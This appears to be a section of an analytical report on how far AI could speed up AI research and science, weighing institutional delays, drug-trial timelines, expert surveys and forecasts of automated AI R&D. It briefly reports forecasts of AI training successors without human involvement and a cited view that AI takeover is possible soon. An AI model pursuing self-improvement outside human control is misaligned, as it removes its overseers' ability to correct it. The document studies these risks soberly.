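Waiting for approval can take much longer than the review itself. If a committee meets once a month and sends an application back for one correction, the researcher loses a month, though the members may have spent only ten minutes on it. An AI system that catches the mistake before submission saves that month. Institutions can save more time by changing the process. Since 2020, most federally funded US studies that run at several sites have had to use one ethics committee instead of one per site.

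Committee decisions account for much less of the delay in drug development. In BIO's data, the average successful drug spent 2.3 years in phase I trials, which mainly test safety, then 3.6 years in phase II and 3.3 years in phase III, which both test whether the drug works. The regulator's review took another 1.3 years. Instant approval would shorten the total from 10.5 years to 9.2, a speed-up of only 1.14 times. AI could help more by finding suitable patients sooner or by predicting which drugs will fail, but a trial that measures three-year survival still has to follow patients for three years.

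The Covid-19 vaccines are the best test of how far institutions can shorten the rest. Pfizer and BioNTech gave their vaccine to the first volunteers in April 2020, and the US regulator authorised emergency use that December. The companies overlapped trial phases that normally run in sequence and began manufacturing before they had the results, while regulators reviewed data as it arrived. But the US regulator still wanted a median of two months of safety data after the final dose, and the main trial had to wait until enough volunteers had caught the disease to compare the groups. If infections had been half as common, that wait would have been about twice as long, regardless of how good the software was.

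Most drugs have no pandemic to attract money and volunteers, so eight months isn't typical, but it shows that ten years is not a fixed minimum. Drugs, like the new enzyme system, contribute little to AI development, so trials mainly affect how soon people would benefit from faster AI research.

### Can AI shorten the institutional steps?

Institutions can change their pace without any change in technology. Texas approved a gas plant in six days and later stopped approvals altogether. But this doesn't mean AI can speed institutions up. To illustrate the difference, consider an invented project that needs a permit, a power plant and a building. By default, its managers finish each step before starting the next. In the last column, the paperwork is still faster, and the company also orders its equipment on the first day.

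| Cause of delay | Default | AI handles the paperwork | AI, and equipment ordered on day one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing and checking documents | 8 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| Public consultation | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Legal challenge | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Waiting for equipment | 12 months | 12 months | No extra time |
| Construction and testing | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |
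| Total | 48 months | 42 months | 30 months |

AI makes the paperwork four times as fast but the project only 1.14 times as fast. Ordering equipment early saves twice as many months as the faster paperwork does. In the last column, the equipment arrives just as the legal challenge ends, so even instant paperwork would save no more time, because the manufacturer's delivery time is now the limit.

To gain those 12 months, the company risks losing the legal challenge and owning turbines with nowhere to put them. A firm with dozens of sites can move the turbines to another site, but a university laboratory that ordered a machine before its grant was approved would have to find the money elsewhere if the grant were refused.

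## Expert surveys and forecasts

Records of past projects show how long construction and trials have taken, but not how soon AI will be able to do the rest of the research. People rely on forecasts for that, and the forecasts often give dates for quite different events.

### Twenty-five researchers

In August and September 2025, researchers interviewed 25 AI experts. All but two believed that an intelligence explosion might follow if AI took over AI research, and 20 of the 25 saw such automation as a "severe and urgent" risk, according to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026). The figures come from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which is based on interviews of 40 to 60 minutes.

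Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, of whom 25 took part. They found seven of the participants through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and personal contacts. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

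People who study self-improvement probably take it more seriously than other AI researchers do, and only 14% of those invited took part. If 40% of the 157 who did not take part also considered it a severe and urgent risk, the share among everyone invited would be about 45%, compared with 80% among participants.

The 14 questions covered how AI might speed up AI research, whether companies would release the systems that did so, and what risks and rules might follow. Participants heard an intelligence explosion defined as growth that becomes self-sustaining and "no longer requires human intervention". This definition combines two claims, so someone who expected progress to accelerate with people still in charge had no obvious way to answer.

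Semafor's summary accurately describes what participants thought was possible, but not what they thought was likely. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 of the 25 transcripts contain doubts about explosive growth. Eleven participants mentioned limited computing power as a constraint, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, and the agents in the shadow evaluations later failed at this.

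Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. University researchers more often saw obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough, though one professor saw nothing to stop AI from doing a PhD student's work. All the company researchers said colleagues discussed the subject regularly, while some academics said raising it could damage a career.

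Each side had an explanation for the other's view. One company researcher said that people in the laboratories had seen earlier objections proved wrong. Sceptics replied that companies exaggerate because they have to impress investors. Both explanations could be true, and people who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies. The two groups had only seven and nine people, so the study is more useful for understanding the disagreement than for measuring it.

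One company researcher expected AI to handle 40-hour software tasks about half the time by around spring 2027, after five more doublings in task length at four months each. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 Claude Mythos Preview could sustain work for at least 16 hours on METR's tasks, compared with the about five hours his schedule implied for that date.

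### The METR pilot study

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute collected probability estimates from eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting many kinds of events.

For the main question, participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. It rises fourfold if a new model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance.

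Tripling the pace of progress is a bigger change than it sounds. If effective compute had grown tenfold a year, it would have grown a millionfold over the six years. At triple that pace, it would grow a millionfold in two years, or a thousandfold a year.

The specialists gave a median probability of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. When METR then asked them to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the specialists' rose only to 20.5%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that the forecasters' estimates increased to 18%, without distinguishing between the two groups. The specialists raised their estimate above 50% when asked to suppose that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. So they seem to have thought that AI could succeed at month-long projects and still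 be unable to do important parts of a researcher's job.

A median of eight answers can shift when one person changes their mind, and on some questions the participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude. METR calls the results only suggestive.

The superforecasters' 8% estimate now looks low. Epoch AI's public index of capabilities began rising almost twice as fast in 2024, and METR has since found that the pace roughly doubled again at Anthropic. Together, these increases would make the pace more than three times what it was before 2024. But the calculation combines two different indexes, the public one provides little information about the years before 2023, and the faster pace would have to last for two years to count.

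### A warning from 22 authors

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) argues that AI is on track to automate most AI R&D within a few years, and possibly all of it. The 22 researchers who wrote it include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They ask governments to require more information from AI companies, develop ways to slow or limit automated research, and prepare for the effects.

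Chan and colleagues calculate what might happen once AI systems do all the research. In their model, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the same chips can run. The result depends on *r*, a version of the growth models' return to research that counts only labour. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

The values come from an earlier study of three areas of AI research, whose central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. On average, these imply that each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

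The 90% ranges for *r* are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so in two of the three areas the data are compatible with progress that fades. The calculation also leaves out shortages of computing power and data. Chan and colleagues point out that the historical estimates of *r* may be too high, because researchers had more chips every year and some of their discoveries may have depended on them. But most estimates ignore progress after a model's initial training, which could make them too low.

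The 17 months are conditional, and the paper gives no jointly agreed date for when they might begin. According to the paper, gains from automation had not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but newer systems were probably approaching it. The author list shows that concern about this extends well beyond the companies' critics, but it is not a survey, because nobody counted the researchers who would have refused to sign.

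The paper cites a "tentative" extrapolation in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028. This assumes that the length of task AI can complete keeps doubling about every three months, as it has since 2024 on METR's tests. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. In May 2026, METR reported that Mythos Preview could complete 3.1-hour tasks with 80% reliability. If that length doubles every three months, it would reach about seven months of full-time work by July 2028. It would reach seven weeks if it doubles every four months, and one week if it doubles every seven months, as it did before 2024.

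### Dates for different events

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of its expert panel in April and May, gives the latest date in this debate. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

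The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065. People often quote 2050 without the condition. With the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century included, the event becomes more likely than not in the late 2050s.

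This is a much harder standard than automating AI research. An AI that ran a whole AI laboratory but did worse than good lawyers or teachers would not meet it.

The AI Futures Project uses a milestone at the other end of the range, the automated coder, which is an AI that takes over an AI company's programming. In the project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, a superhuman version arrives in 2027. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* uses METR's test of task length and also requires the AI to work at least as quickly and cheaply as people. The project also forecasts a later milestone, a superhuman AI researcher that can automate all of AI R&D.

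Clark's forecast is for AI development with even less human involvement. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that he sees a 30% chance by 2027, and about 60% by the end of 2028, that an AI can train a more capable successor with no human involved. OpenAI's automated researcher is a company target, not a forecast, and OpenAI's description of it leaves room for human direction.

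Forecasts that include physical work are rarer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the combined capacity of the world's largest data centres to reach 92 GW by the end of 2030, up from 36 GW in 2024. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a much bolder forecast for biology in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*.

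| Event | Date or probability | Does the event itself require physical work? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | 2027, in the *AI 2027* scenario | No |
| AI completes research projects lasting months | Mid-2028, in an extrapolation cited by Chan and colleagues | No |
| AI researcher that advances deep learning and alignment | March 2028, OpenAI's target | No |
| AI trains its successor without people | 30% by 2027, 60% by end of 2028 (Clark) | No, if existing chips are enough |
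| Two years of AI progress equal to the six from 2018 | Before 2029: 20% (specialists), 8% (superforecasters) | Not necessarily, since better software counts |
| AI outperforms professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 | No |
| Largest data centres reach 92 GW | End of 2030 | Yes |
| 50 to 100 years of progress in biology | Within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI (Amodei) | Yes |

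Someone could, without contradiction, expect an automated coder in 2027, an automated AI researcher in 2028 and AGI, as the survey defines it, in 2050. But they would have to explain why an AI that can do AI research would need another 22 years to master other office work. Slow progress in research, a lack of data about other jobs, or a panel reluctant to agree that the standard had been met could each explain part of the gap.

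Forecasters also disagree about the same events. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open. If that length doubled every four months, it would reach eight hours in less than six months, so the experts either expected the trend to slow sharply or hadn't followed it closely.

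Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted developments in 2025 about as well as those who expected it later, so past accuracy doesn't yet show which group is right about the longer term. The two groups may agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what those scores will lead to.

### Forecasts after METR's November assessment

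METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled led several forecasters, including the AI writer Benjamin Todd, to bring their dates forward. In an earlier post, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd had thought it "too early to tell". In November, thezvi quoted his extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

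In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of full automation of AI R&D in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He presents this as a disagreement with the AI Futures Project, whose estimate is therefore presumably higher. He also reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants development to pause. Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting, and warns against plans that work only if the crucial events happen in 2027.

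A few months of data can support very different dates. If the share of Anthropic's AI R&D that Claude leads was exactly 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August, at least three growth curves fit both points. If the share keeps rising by about four percentage points a month, it reaches 100% in early 2028. If it follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again, it passes 99% in June 2027. If it keeps multiplying at the same rate, it reaches 100% in November 2026. Todd's date falls between June 2027 and early 2028.

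Each curve also assumes that the remaining work resembles the work already automated. Companies tend to automate the easiest tasks first, and the last 10% could include judgements that nobody knows how to test. The curves depend on ratings made by Anthropic's own models, so a given rating must mean the same thing over time. They also assume that Anthropic will keep adding chips and staff, and that neither the company nor a government will slow the work down. Some forecasters who expect rapid automation are campaigning for a pause, which would delay automation past the dates they predict.

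Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* tests such extrapolations against company data. He finds that the length of real research tasks that AI completed at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. He argues that benchmarks favour tasks with clear answers, while real work is messier. This is a good reason to distrust a forecast that converts benchmark scores directly into months of research. But Naam's data also cover only a few months, and little, if any, of the data comes from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

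Cautious forecasts have been wrong too. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an earlier Redwood Research post, predicted that Anthropic's forecast would prove clearly wrong by mid-2027, and said AI might make research engineering about twice as fast by early 2027. By October 2026, METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's overall progress had already doubled in speed, which is harder to achieve than doubling the speed of research engineering. The post may still be right about AGI.

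### How much can intelligence speed up biology?

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei asks about the marginal return to intelligence, which is how much more people can achieve by adding intelligence while everything else stays the same. This return falls when something else is scarce, just as an air force with too few planes gains little from more pilots. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, some questions lack data, laws and institutions can delay a treatment that works, and physical laws set a final limit.

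Amodei nevertheless expects powerful AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He argues that intelligence can work around many of the obstacles over time, by designing better experiments, inventing faster measuring tools and finding ways to change institutions.

His forecast amounts to a tenfold speed-up. If every project had to finish ten times as fast, the steps that AI can't shorten could take no more than a tenth of the project's current length. An average successful drug now spends 10.5 years in trials and review, and that would have to fall to about a year, close to the pace of the Covid-19 vaccines.

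Better drugs could make some trials smaller. If half of patients recover without treatment and a drug raises that to 60%, a trial needs roughly 400 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. If the drug raises it to 90%, about 20 in each group are enough. Recruiting 40 patients takes much less time than recruiting 800, though following them takes just as long. AI could also produce ten times as many results by running ten times as many projects at once, but that would require far more laboratories and patients, and the first results would not arrive any sooner.

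Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical advances forward by years or decades, but warn that even AI that is generally superior to people might not speed up technology significantly, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. A PhD student whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected AI to reach research milestones later in biology, chemistry and drug discovery, where confirming that a drug works can take months or years in the laboratory.

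Amodei and the more cautious forecasters agree on what causes the delays but disagree on whether a more intelligent system can remove most of them within a decade or will mainly run into them sooner. Participants in METR's pilot study were similarly split. For four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the specialists gave median probabilities above 18% and the superforecasters below 0.5%. The gap remained when both groups assumed that AI progress had become three or even ten times as fast. The superforecasters did not expect faster software alone to transform the physical world, citing technical and physical barriers and human intervention.

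Evidence from self-driving laboratories gives Amodei's premise limited support so far, because the few comparisons with experts showed much smaller savings than comparisons with random search did. More capable systems may save more, but a tenfold speed-up would also require shortening the remaining experiments or persuading regulators to accept fewer of them.
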